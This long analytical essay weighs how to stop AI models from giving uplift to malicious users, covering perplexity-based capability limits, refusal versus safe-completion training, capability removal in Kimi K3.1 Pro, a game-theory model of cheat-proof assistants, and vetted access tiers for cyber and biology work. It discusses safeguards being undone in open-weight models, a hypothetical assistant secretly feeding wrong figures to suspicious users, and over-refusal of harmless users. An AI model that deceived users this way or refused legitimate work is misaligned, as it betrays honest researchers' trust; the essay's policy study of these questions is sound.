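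This argument is least convincing when applied to the people who worry Persson and Savulescu. Leong's example of wisdom includes good strategy and coordination, which would both be useful to a group planning a massacre. He admits that wisdom and responsibility don't always go together and says he treats them together for simplicity, but the argument works only if they go together in dangerous people. He also recognizes that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom, because developers can use problems with known answers. A developer can check a proof, but may have to wait decades to learn whether advice about a country's future was wise.

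Elicit makes software that helps people find and interpret scientific research. In an October 2025 talk, published as *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, its chief executive asks how people's ability to understand and steer the world could grow faster than their ability to change or destroy it. He divides the work into raising the floor, which means helping everyone reason better, and raising the ceiling, which means understanding things better than anyone does now.

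One way to raise the floor is to add notes that give context to misleading posts on social media. Readers of X already write these notes, and by the time of the talk other readers had accepted the first one written by an AI system. Another way is to publish tests of how much each model flatters its users, how often events it calls 70 per cent likely happen, and whether it favours the company that made it. AI systems could raise the ceiling by talking to every member of a group separately to help the group reach a decision, or by mapping out many possible futures for a country and how people might respond to each.

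Most such tools also raise capability. Tomasik admits that forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, would indirectly speed up technology, and that armed forces might use them in an arms race. Better education increases wisdom but also speeds up technology. A system that could plan for a country's possible futures as well as AlphaGo plays Go would help a health ministry prepare for an epidemic, but it would also help an attacker predict the ministry's response.

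Under the formula, a tool that raises capability can still do more good than harm if it speeds up value improvement by a larger proportion than capability growth. If a tool makes value improvement 20 per cent faster and capability growth 5 per cent faster, values will be about 14 per cent further along when capability becomes dangerous than they would have been without the tool. If the percentages are reversed, values will be about 12 per cent less far along. A published test for flattery probably helps on balance, since it is of little use to an attacker. A general planning system could easily do more harm than good. Nobody has measured these proportions, so a government that funded "wisdom tools" as a group might speed up capability more than values.

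People also have to use the tools. Elicit's chief executive suggests that getting people to adopt them may be the most important task, and he thinks there may be only six to twelve months between AI that can speed up AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Adoption is even harder for moral advisers, since the people who most need one are the least likely to want it. Differential progress could make voters and officials better at responding to dangerous technology, and might be worth doing for that reason alone, but it is less useful against the few people who intend harm.

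### Whether anyone could make uplift wait

Tomasik warns that a halt could backfire if the developers racing for breakthroughs kept going while more careful people stopped to think and fell behind. One example is an American slowdown that China doesn't join, though he thinks the harm would be small compared with the benefit of slower technology worldwide. He argues that the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so other countries might feel less pressure if it slowed down. That argument is weaker when a rival is close behind and believes it can take the lead.

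Leong thinks capabilities inevitably spread. He points to the strong open-source community, the career rewards researchers get for publishing, and the difficulty of stopping espionage. Governments can inspect the huge data centres where companies train the largest models, which makes a halt on new training more practical than a halt on ideas. But governments can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so waiting can postpone only the capabilities that nobody has released.

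Suppose the leading companies stop increasing their models' capabilities for two years, while open-weight models start eight months behind and keep improving at the same pace. The open-weight developers would catch up after eight months and be ahead for the remaining 16. They might progress more slowly without the leaders' work to learn from, but they would still end up ahead unless they slowed to a third of their former pace or less. By then, some law-abiding users would probably have switched to the open models, where no company could see what they asked.

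Uneven obedience also affects whether a halt breaks even. Suppose a ten-year halt would cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.2 percentage points if everybody obeyed, which is more than the 0.125 needed. If hospitals and universities obey but half of the malicious users get the capability elsewhere, the reduction falls to about 0.1 points, which is too little. The delay would still lead to almost as many deaths, because the people who obey are mostly the ones who would have done good with the capability. For a halt to break even, nearly all the developers capable of making the next advance would have to agree to it, including those who publish their models.

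### The 2026 proposals for limits

OpenAI has proposed an agreement of this kind, although it wants to pace development rather than stop it. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is:

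(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, which would hold until developers agreed to lower it.

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a fuller proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may surpass people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety and security grew. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never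 build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than give up humanity's control over its future.

The proposal addresses some problems of a halt. It would apply to rivals as well as OpenAI, and it would not postpone useful capabilities indefinitely, because each limit could loosen. But it depends on voluntary agreement, and a company that already has a strong model may lose less from a shared limit than a competitor trying to catch up.

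Perplexity may also be a poor measure of capability. Developers can improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful results. A company could use this to make a model much better at, say, breaking into computer networks without making it any better at predicting text, so the model would become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

Perplexity would be an even poorer measure of uplift, because it leaves out the user. Two models with the same perplexity might give a novice very different amounts of help with a virus if one refused to discuss the subject. A limit on uplift would need trials with people, which take months and have so far produced uncertain results.

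These proposals would make capability wait for safeguards, whether or not users' values improved. Altman and Brockman would also loosen the limits as people's own capabilities grow, since the concern is how far AI surpasses people. Persson and Savulescu would consider that dangerous, because they see more capable people as part of the problem. Altman and Brockman want to keep humanity in control of AI, but a user with full control of an assistant could still use it to poison people.

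Safeguards do have one practical advantage as a condition, which is that a company can test them. It can pay people to try to break a safeguard and hold back a model that fails, but it has no comparable way to find out whether its users have become less willing to kill.

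## Building the restraint into the assistant

An assistant can decline to help someone who plans to poison people, whereas a drug that enhances their abilities would keep working. Philosophers have long argued over a far more powerful restraint, Savulescu and Persson's hypothetical God Machine, and some of their objections also apply to assistants.

### The God Machine and a refusing assistant

Persson and Savulescu imagine a computer, the God Machine, that would stop people from deciding to commit murder, torture or rape. It could change a thought within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. They exempt lesser wrongs because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they compare the machine with the law, which already forbids the serious crimes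 that the machine would make impossible.

| | God Machine | Assistant that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An intention, which it reads directly | A request, whose purpose or likely harm the model has to infer |
| What it does | Changes the person's mind | Withholds help |
| What the person can still do | Nothing gravely immoral | Act alone or find help elsewhere |
| Whether the person notices | No | Usually |
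| Whom it covers | Everyone | Users of that assistant |
| Who sets the rules | An elected assembly, within fixed limits | The developer, within the law |

The most important difference is that a refusal leaves people with the abilities they already had. A would-be poisoner who can't get a toxic dose from an assistant can still look for it in a library. At most, refusal brings his uplift ratio back to 1, because it removes only what the assistant would have added. Refusal is therefore a weak defence against people who are dangerous without AI, but a fitting response to the worry that AI makes more people dangerous.

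Persson and Savulescu added the elected assembly later, after Harris asked who would review the machine. They suggest that the assembly could reclassify borderline acts, for example by banning one that had become common. Killing and torturing innocent people would stay on a permanent blacklist, and the machine would stop assembly members from voting to take either act off it.

Developers' rules have similar layers. Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that OpenAI and Anthropic both combine a few rules no customer can override with behaviour customers can adjust. Google lets developers vary some of its filters but always blocks certain core harms, and xAI gives more weight to users' control. But the companies write these rules themselves, and no elected assembly can change whether an act falls under the fixed rules or the adjustable ones.

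### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his main objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that good has to be a choice, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". People living under the God Machine might never commit murder, but on his view they would deserve no credit for it.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a case based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You weigh the reasons and decide rightly on your own, so it never operates. You seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else who decided for the same reasons. Similarly, someone who chooses to stay in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, stays freely.

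Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you are no longer free to travel, even if you never try to. He also imagines seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it. If the God Machine swapped the painkillers for sugar pills, they would have lost control over the end of their lives, even if they died without ever taking the pills.

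Both sides can be right, because deserving praise for a choice is different from having other options. But the Frankfurt case supports the defense of the God Machine less than it seems to, since the person in the Frankfurt case doesn't know about the mechanism. Young (2020) points out in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* that people living under the machine would know about it. They would have no good grounds to praise themselves or anyone else for not committing atrocities that nobody could commit.

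Very little of this applies to an assistant that refuses. A man who can't get poisoning instructions from it still has to decide whether to go ahead, and he is as free to do wrong as he was before he asked. He deserves credit if he thinks better of the plan, but not if he gives up only because he can't manage without help, and in that case he may try again later.

The passport case applies slightly more. When an assistant refuses, it withholds something people didn't have before AI, whereas the government took away something its citizen already had. This difference will shrink if people come to depend on assistants for work they once did themselves. The sugar pills resemble a restraint that works in secret. If an assistant gave wrong figures to users it found suspicious while appearing to help, it might stop a poisoner, but it could also ruin the experiment of an honest researcher who had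 no reason to check. An open refusal at least lets her know she has to look elsewhere.

Douglas compares Harris's position with a traditional defence of belief in God, which holds that the freedom to do evil is worth the evil it allows. Persson and Savulescu think the value of such freedom is tiny compared with the harm to victims. Developers of assistants can mostly avoid this dispute, because a refusal removes so little freedom that even a modest reduction in harm could justify it.

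### Freedom under a power that could interfere

Sparrow objects to the power behind the God Machine rather than to what the machine does with it. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom partly as non-domination, meaning that nobody else has you in their power. Pettit's example is a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, yet he isn't free, because the master could stop him at any time. The God Machine likewise has the means to control any motive, even if it only ever changes murderous ones. Sparrow concludes that it would take away people's freedom altogether, not just their freedom to do evil.

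A company that runs an assistant has far less power than this, since it can't change its users' minds at will or stop them from leaving. But it can read their conversations, change its rules overnight or close their accounts, and a small business that has built its work around one assistant may find it hard to switch. The company has power over such users even if it never abuses it, so this objection applies here better than Harris's does.

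The objection is more serious when users can't easily switch assistants. If five companies offer equally good assistants with different rules, none of them has much power over anyone. If all five agree on the same rules, or four go out of business, people who object have no alternative. But the choice that protects honest users also lets a would-be poisoner try one assistant after another. Developers have to coordinate to make refusals hard to avoid, and this gives them more power over everyone.

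The best way to reduce the conflict is probably for companies to share very few rules. They could all refuse to help with mass killing and each set their own rules on everything else. Outside review of the shared rules would also help, as the elected assembly would for the God Machine, because users would no longer depend entirely on the companies' goodwill.

Sparrow also contrasts moral education with biological manipulation. Teachers must be ready to justify what they teach, and a pupil with a good argument may change a teacher's mind, whereas someone who manipulates another person's brain treats that person as an object. By this standard, an assistant that explains its refusal is better than one that only refuses. But it can't be as open to argument as a good teacher, because a poisoner could also argue for its help. Users who think a refusal is mistaken need a way to appeal to people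 at the company, who can check facts the model can't verify.

### Judging the user or judging the answer

Developers first taught models to refuse by training them to recognise unsafe requests. The model either answers in full or declines, depending largely on what the user seems to want. This approach comes closest to the God Machine, except that a model has to infer people's intentions from their words, which the God Machine can detect directly. A poisoner can claim to work on vaccines, and a vaccine researcher may sound like a poisoner if she words her question bluntly.

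Even if a model were accurate, most of the people it refused would be harmless. Suppose a million people ask about toxic doses and ten of them mean harm. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the ten and only 1 per cent of everyone else, it turns away nine malicious users and about 10,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever malicious users are very rare.

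OpenAI changed its approach in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that judges the harm an answer could do instead of the user's intention. The model first learns to reason about the company's safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for being helpful and penalizes it for unsafe content, more heavily when the harm is more severe. The model can also earn reward by helping indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

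In a simplified version, the reward is a score for helpfulness minus a score for harm. Suppose someone asks how much of an ingredient would be toxic.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact lethal dose and how quickly it acts | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| General explanation and the published safe limit | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The model learns to give the general explanation, whoever is asking. For a question about a pandemic virus, even a general explanation might score 20 for harm, so refusing would earn the highest reward. For a question about table salt, the full answer might score almost nothing for harm, so the model would learn to give it.

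OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it had trained in this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and more helpful, and its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. GPT-5 was also a newer model, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, but controlled experiments found effects in the same direction.

This design makes lying about one's purpose less useful, since a false story doesn't make the answer any less dangerous. But the vaccine researcher may need the exact figure, and she gets the same partial answer as the poisoner. To give her more, a company needs another way to establish who she is, such as vetted access. Judging answers one at a time can also miss a dangerous project that a user has split into 30 questions with harmless answers, because only someone who looked at all 30 together would notice the plan.

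Developers can train an assistant to refuse and still be helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports criticism that refusal training is often shallow and brittle because models learn a manner of refusing more than they learn to avoid harmful content. It proposes adding an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. This would partly meet Sparrow's demand for reasons, and it might help a user who was still undecided.

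### Removing a capability for everyone

A developer can also try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model, so that less depends on the model's refusals. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and tested how well both versions could exploit real software flaws.

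| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Moonshot achieved its aim in the narrow sense that the released model scored below DeepSeek's, while the uncut version would have scored above it. But the released model still solved almost nine-tenths as many tasks as the uncut version, and an attacker who switched to it from Kimi K3 would gain about 48 percentage points.

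This may be partly because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Constantin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. A model that understands software that well can probably work out many attacks without studying examples. Developers might have more success with skills that depend on specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular virus, but the Kimi scores are not evidence either way.

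Capability removal has one clear advantage over both kinds of refusal, because no false story can persuade a model to use knowledge it lacks. It is also blunter, since a company that wants to test its own software for weaknesses loses as much help as a criminal does and can't get that help back by appealing or verifying its identity. Removal is therefore most attractive for skills that almost no honest users need.

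### Assistants that bind their users

Refusals protect other people from the user, but a restraint can also benefit the user. If a trader's assistant cannot cheat, strangers have a reason to deal with her. Ao and Wu use a mathematical model to study who would choose such an assistant and what would happen to the population over time.

In their model, two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate or defect (cheat the other). With the numbers that Ao and Wu use as an illustration, the payoffs are:

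| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators gain extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by defecting. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

A conditional cooperator who thinks the other person will cooperate with probability q expects 6q if she cooperates and 5q + (1 − q) if she defects, so cooperating is better only if q is above one-half. Selfish people never cooperate, so if conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, they all defect too, and everyone gets 1.

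Now suppose people choose an assistant before they play, and each can see the other's choice. They can pick an unconstrained assistant, which can cooperate or defect, or a "moral AI", which can only cooperate. When a conditional cooperator sees that a stranger uses the moral AI, she knows he will cooperate, so she cooperates too. A selfish person can't use the moral AI to win trust and then cheat, because choosing it means giving up the option to cheat.

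Let x be the share of people who are conditional cooperators. A conditional cooperator who is the only person using the moral AI expects a payoff of 6x, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate with her and selfish people will cheat her. Without the AI she would get 1, so she gains by adopting it if x is above one-sixth. When x is between one-sixth and one-half, the moral AI produces cooperation that would not happen without it.

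But not every conditional cooperator adopts it. If all the others had done so, the last one would do better with an unconstrained assistant, which would let her cooperate with them and still defend herself against selfish people. The share of conditional cooperators who adopt the moral AI settles at:

a = 1 − (1 − x) / 5x

Selfish people gain the most, because they get a payoff of 5 whenever they meet someone who uses the moral AI. The payoffs in the next table don't include the satisfaction of cooperating.

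| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more will slowly become more common, perhaps because people imitate those who do well. The population then moves down the table. As conditional cooperators become rarer, a user of the moral AI is more likely to meet someone who will cheat her, so fewer people adopt it. Once conditional cooperators fall to one-sixth of the population, nobody does. Without the moral AI, a population that began with 40 per cent conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent, because everyone would have defected and earned the same. With it, people cooperate for a while, but the population ends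 up more selfish.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition may favour AI systems with fewer moral constraints, since they can behave well when it is useful but are not limited to doing so. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion by almost the opposite route. In their model, the constraint attracts users, and demand disappears only because the constraint changes who is left to want it.

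The decline in conditional cooperators stops earlier if the restraint is less visible. If people can see a stranger's choice of assistant only 80 per cent of the time, adoption ends when conditional cooperators are down to about 21 per cent. A restraint that works most of the time but sometimes fails has the opposite effect. If users can get round it 10 per cent of the time, the moral AI remains attractive until conditional cooperators are down to about 15.5 per cent, so selfishness spreads further.

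The outlook improves if people can refuse to deal with one another. Suppose each person can see which assistant the other uses and can walk away for a payoff below 3. One stable outcome is that everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it because otherwise nobody will deal with them. Everyone earns 3, so selfish people do no better or worse than others.

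But refusal doesn't guarantee this outcome. Other stable outcomes still favour selfish people, and none favours conditional cooperators. If the payoff from walking away is 0.5, selfish people can have the advantage even when conditional cooperators are only one-twelfth of the population, a level at which nobody in the basic model would use the moral AI. The long-run result depends on which habit people settle into, and large institutions might be able to influence that. For example, if most banks dealt only with agents that couldn't cheat, selfish customers would have a strong reason to use one.

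The model covers single dealings between strangers and leaves out reputation, which often hurts cheaters in real life. Ao and Wu also offer no data on whether, or how fast, people's preferences change with their earnings. The model is better evidence about fraud and broken contracts than about mass killing, because someone who plans to poison people isn't seeking a trade with them. Still, it suggests that a voluntary restraint has the same weakness as voluntary moral enhancement, unless other people insist on the restraint.

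### Restraints that developers cannot enforce

All these designs work best when the model runs on its developer's computers, where the company can improve the model's refusals after a failure and watch for users who split a harmful project across many questions. The company can't do either once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. According to Constantin, safety researchers have warned that such models' safeguards lag behind those of closed models.

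Kimi K3 shows how little an open model's own safeguards may achieve. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, evaluated it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), after Moonshot launched the model in July and before the planned release of its weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. It was still much weaker than the best models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. Moonshot then published the weights and within three months released a far more capable successor.

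Once a model has been downloaded, removing a capability is a more lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse. A user can undo a refusal just by changing how the model responds, but to restore a missing skill they have to find suitable training material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise and computing power. That extra work would probably stop a casual criminal, but not a state or a well-funded group.

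A private copy removes most of Sparrow's worry about domination, because its owner no longer depends on a company. But it also means nobody can hold the owner to a restraint, even one he claims to have accepted. In Ao and Wu's model, strangers trust the moral AI because its user can't make it cheat. Someone with an open-weight model could retrain it to cheat and keep the trusted name. Some agents already exchange descriptions of their identity, provider and capabilities, but these don't certify what an agent is unable to do. Without certification, strangers would have little reason to trust the name, and honest users would gain nothing by accepting the restraint.

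## Granting access by the user's intentions

A developer has to learn something about a vaccine researcher before it can give her a less cautious answer than a poisoner would get. Gordon and Ragonese's two-stage proposal for cognitive enhancement is an early attempt to work out who should get such access and on what conditions.

### Moral enhancement as an entry requirement

Gordon and Ragonese want a policy that takes the danger from a malicious minority seriously without delaying cognitive progress or the search for moral enhancement more than necessary. Their first stage reserves cognitive enhancement for researchers working on moral enhancement, and regulators would favour the enhancements most likely to speed up that work. The researchers might be developing drugs, brain implants or Socratic AI advisers like Lara's.

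In the second stage, once moral enhancement was safe and effective, anyone who accepted it could also have cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese would not force moral enhancement on people, because they think imposing a medical intervention violates a person's control over their own body. But they expect the rule to attract people who want a better memory and would never have sought moral enhancement for its own sake.

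The second stage has a great advantage over vetting, because nobody would have to find out beforehand what applicants wanted. A would-be poisoner who wanted a sharper mind would have to either take an effective moral enhancement, which would stop him wanting to poison people, or go without the sharper mind. This partly solves the problem that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer. However, the enhancement would have to work on the worst applicants, not just on most people. It would also have to last, since a drug might wear off while its user kept everything he had learned in the meantime.

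The first stage has no such advantage, because the researchers would receive cognitive enhancement before any moral enhancement existed. Gordon and Ragonese consider the objection that one of these researchers might be evil. They answer that someone bent on mass destruction is far less likely to be in a small, carefully chosen group than in the whole population. They also propose that psychologists screen the candidates for deeply dangerous traits, ignoring ordinary moral flaws.

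Most of the safety here comes from the group's small size. By the earlier estimate of how common willing people are, a group of 1,000 is very unlikely to include one, even without profiling. But this assumes that the researchers resemble everyone else, and a malicious person has a reason to join a group that receives special abilities. The FBI concluded that an army biodefence scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, so it isn't safe to assume that everyone drawn to protective work wants to protect people.

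An enhancement might also leak to the public by accident or mistake. Gordon and Ragonese accept this risk because they think it is more dangerous to go without moral enhancement while existing threats continue. They don't try to estimate either risk. Their argument would be weaker for AI, since a stolen model, unlike a stolen drug, never runs out.

Gordon and Ragonese's reply on inequality is less convincing. Bostrom and Roache worry that an enhanced elite would gain power through higher incomes, better planning and greater influence over others. Gordon and Ragonese answer that the first stage limits enhancement to a minority, and that the second lets in anyone who volunteers for moral enhancement. But limiting an advantage to a minority is how an elite forms. Admitting volunteers is a better answer, at least if they can afford to take part. Gordon and Ragonese admit that some inequality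 would remain, but argue that it would be a smaller evil than the risk to humanity's survival.

An AI developer could try to copy the entry requirement by making users complete a course with a moral adviser before giving them more capability. But a poisoner could pass the course by giving the right answers without changing his values, whereas a drug that worked would change them. Developers have therefore built schemes that resemble the first stage, choosing whom to trust without trying to change anyone's values.

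### What security researchers have to show

The most detailed schemes cover computer security, where honest and criminal work can look identical. A professional tester and a thief may break into a company's network in the same way, but only the tester has the owner's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both sort applicants into tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults on a paid plan, and organisations | Checking code, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
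| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with occasional exceptions | Authorised break-in tests, building attacks to prove that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, normally for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, normally for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, aircraft and bank transfers |

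According to OpenAI's instructions, an individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security expertise and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers how risky the request is and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

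Blue users get fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to models trained for security work, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, gives OpenAI's results for a set of sensitive requests, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can have, completed 95 per cent. Some of the gap may be due to skill, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for such tasks, but most of it is probably due to refusals. Without Red, users therefore get almost no uplift for this kind of work.

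Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until the company revised it in October 2026. Individuals now need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A company's own testing team must show that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance, and must provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from a past test. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

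Approval loosens only the restrictions on cybersecurity, so a verified security researcher gets no extra help with biological viruses. Every tier still forbids extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data, and any request with "stated malicious intent". That last rule affects only malicious people who reveal their intent. Most users must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, and by default people review warnings from its automated systems. OpenAI likewise doesn't promise approved users that it will delete their data immediately. Both companies can revoke access.

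### What biologists have to show

Biologists face a similar problem, because someone who asks how a virus spreads could be working on a vaccine or a weapon. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It has since set up several ways around those safeguards.

The route to the most capable models gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of life sciences models that OpenAI introduced in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an organisation needs research with a clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for safety. It should give access only to people with an approved need. The person who applies must also pass a government ID check.

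OpenAI then places the organisation in one of two tiers, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and the Research tier covers frontier work. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. That makes sense if Research users have passed a harder review, but it means OpenAI relies most on its first judgement in the tier where a mistake could do the most damage.

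Rosalind Biodefense, which began in May 2026, sponsors access for people who build defences against outbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, universities, non-profit groups, smaller companies and teams linked to governments can apply from anywhere in the world. Their work might include detecting outbreaks early, modelling the spread of disease or developing treatments. Applicants describe their team and project and answer questions about biosecurity and access controls. During an Ebola outbreak, OpenAI also gave GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccines. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI rules out using this access for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful.

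Organisations that only need OpenAI's general models to refuse less often can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Their project has to fit their institution's mission, and they may use the models only for the work described in their application. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and most must compensate OpenAI if someone else sues over it.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less about how it chooses people. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) announced that the company was giving "trusted researchers" its latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. It counted more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the previous year. The announcement describes no tests that applicants must pass, and it mentions monitoring only as one step in the company's general safety process. Axios'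 *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) adds that Google's safety framework counts such access as a "low-risk" restricted release, not a public deployment. A dangerous system is low-risk only if the people using it really are trustworthy, so the label depends on how well Google vets them.

### How the evidence of intention misleads

Companies that grant access by users' intentions cannot observe those intentions, so they look at each person's identity, employer, role, stated purpose and past use. These facts tend to go with good intentions but don't guarantee them. A vaccine researcher and a poisoner could both have a valid passport, a university job and a doctorate in toxicology, and submit the same description of their work.

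Some applicants will lie. Under OpenAI's biology terms, a false statement is a serious breach of contract, which may deter a university but would hardly deter someone planning a massacre. Qualifications are harder to fake, but the expertise behind them is also what makes a malicious expert dangerous. The users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 over possible weapons work were scientists, so at least some might have met a requirement for scientific training.

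Other applicants will be honest when they apply, but their intentions or circumstances will change later. A researcher who wins approval in January might join an extremist group in June, or face threats from a government that is holding her family. Customers have to tell OpenAI if the information in their biology application changes, but she would have strong reasons not to. Monitoring can help once she asks for something unusual, but a harmful project that closely resembles her normal work may never look unusual.

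An account can also end up with the wrong person. This is like the leak that Gordon and Ragonese discuss, and the companies take it seriously. Anthropic makes organisations replace the digital keys that connect their software to its models at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. From 15 December 2026, even its lowest tier will require a sign-in method that resists fake login pages. Neither rule will stop a colleague from using an unlocked computer.

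Institutions can have bad aims too. The Soviet Union ran much of its secret biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat had a legal name, qualified scientists and strict internal security, so it might have looked like a strong applicant. In an earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic said it considers the laws an organisation operates under and whether someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI, by contrast, seeks out defence-science organisations for its biology programme. The two policies cover different fields, but they show that ties to defence can count for or against an applicant.

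### What a 99 per cent accurate test would do

Suppose that a million people apply for a capability and ten of them are malicious. The company's test is right 99 per cent of the time about both malicious and honest applicants. These figures are illustrative, and no real test of intention is known to be this good. The results would be:

Malicious applicants caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Honest applicants rejected: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

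Only about one rejected applicant in a thousand would be malicious. The chance that at least one malicious applicant got through would be 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 per cent.

A test that rejects 10,000 innocent people may still be worth using. If the capability is worth $1,000 a year to each of them, and a life is valued at $10 million, as before, the wrongful rejections cost $10 million a year, or the equivalent of one life. The test is then better than giving everyone access if the 9.9 people it catches would otherwise have killed more than one person a year between them, or about 0.1 each. If they were thieves, each would have to do about $1 million of damage a year.

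Making everybody wait would also stop the remaining 0.1 malicious applicants, but it would take the capability from another 990,000 honest people, at a cost of $990 million. This would be worth it only if the average malicious user would kill at least about 990 people a year.

| Expected deaths a year from each malicious user with access | Best policy on these figures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.1 | Give everyone access |
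| 0.1 to 990 | Test applicants |
| More than 990 | Give nobody access |

A published toxic dose should probably be open to everyone. If a poisoner could easily find the figure elsewhere, the assistant might add only a one in 100 chance of a death, or 0.01 expected deaths. With help on a pandemic virus, a malicious user with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people would cause 1,000 expected deaths, so even this excellent test of intentions wouldn't be good enough. Vetting makes the most sense for capabilities between these extremes, which probably include many computer attacks.

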